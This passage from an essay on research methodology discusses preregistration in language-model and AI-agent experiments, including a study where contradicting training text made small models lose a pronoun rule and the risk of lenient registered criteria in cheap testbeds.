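Li and Sreedhar (2026) made such a commitment in *Natural Ungrokking*, a study of how small language models learn and lose simple rules, such as using "she" after a girl's name. Before looking at the relevant data, they registered their predictions, their thresholds, and the conditions under which a result would count as neither a pass nor a failure. In one experiment, they changed some of the training text to contradict the rule and predicted that the models would lose it. All three models did, but the change also damaged unrelated abilities in two of them, so Li and Sreedhar followed the registered conditions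 and threw out a result that supported their prediction. They also reported predictions that failed, including one that missed by 0.008.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap experiments need registration more than expensive ones, because researchers can run many versions and publish the one that worked. It is replying to Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The same argument applies to testbeds. Each of Chanin's synthetic SAEs took less than half an hour to train on one graphics processor, so a defender of a method could try dozens of settings in a day, and so could a critic looking for a failure.

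A test can be lenient even when its criteria are registered in advance. A method's defender can register a passing mark so low that noise would reach it, or conditions for throwing out results so broad that hardly any failure counts. Readers can judge whether those conditions are too broad only if researchers report how many tests they threw out and how the method did on them.
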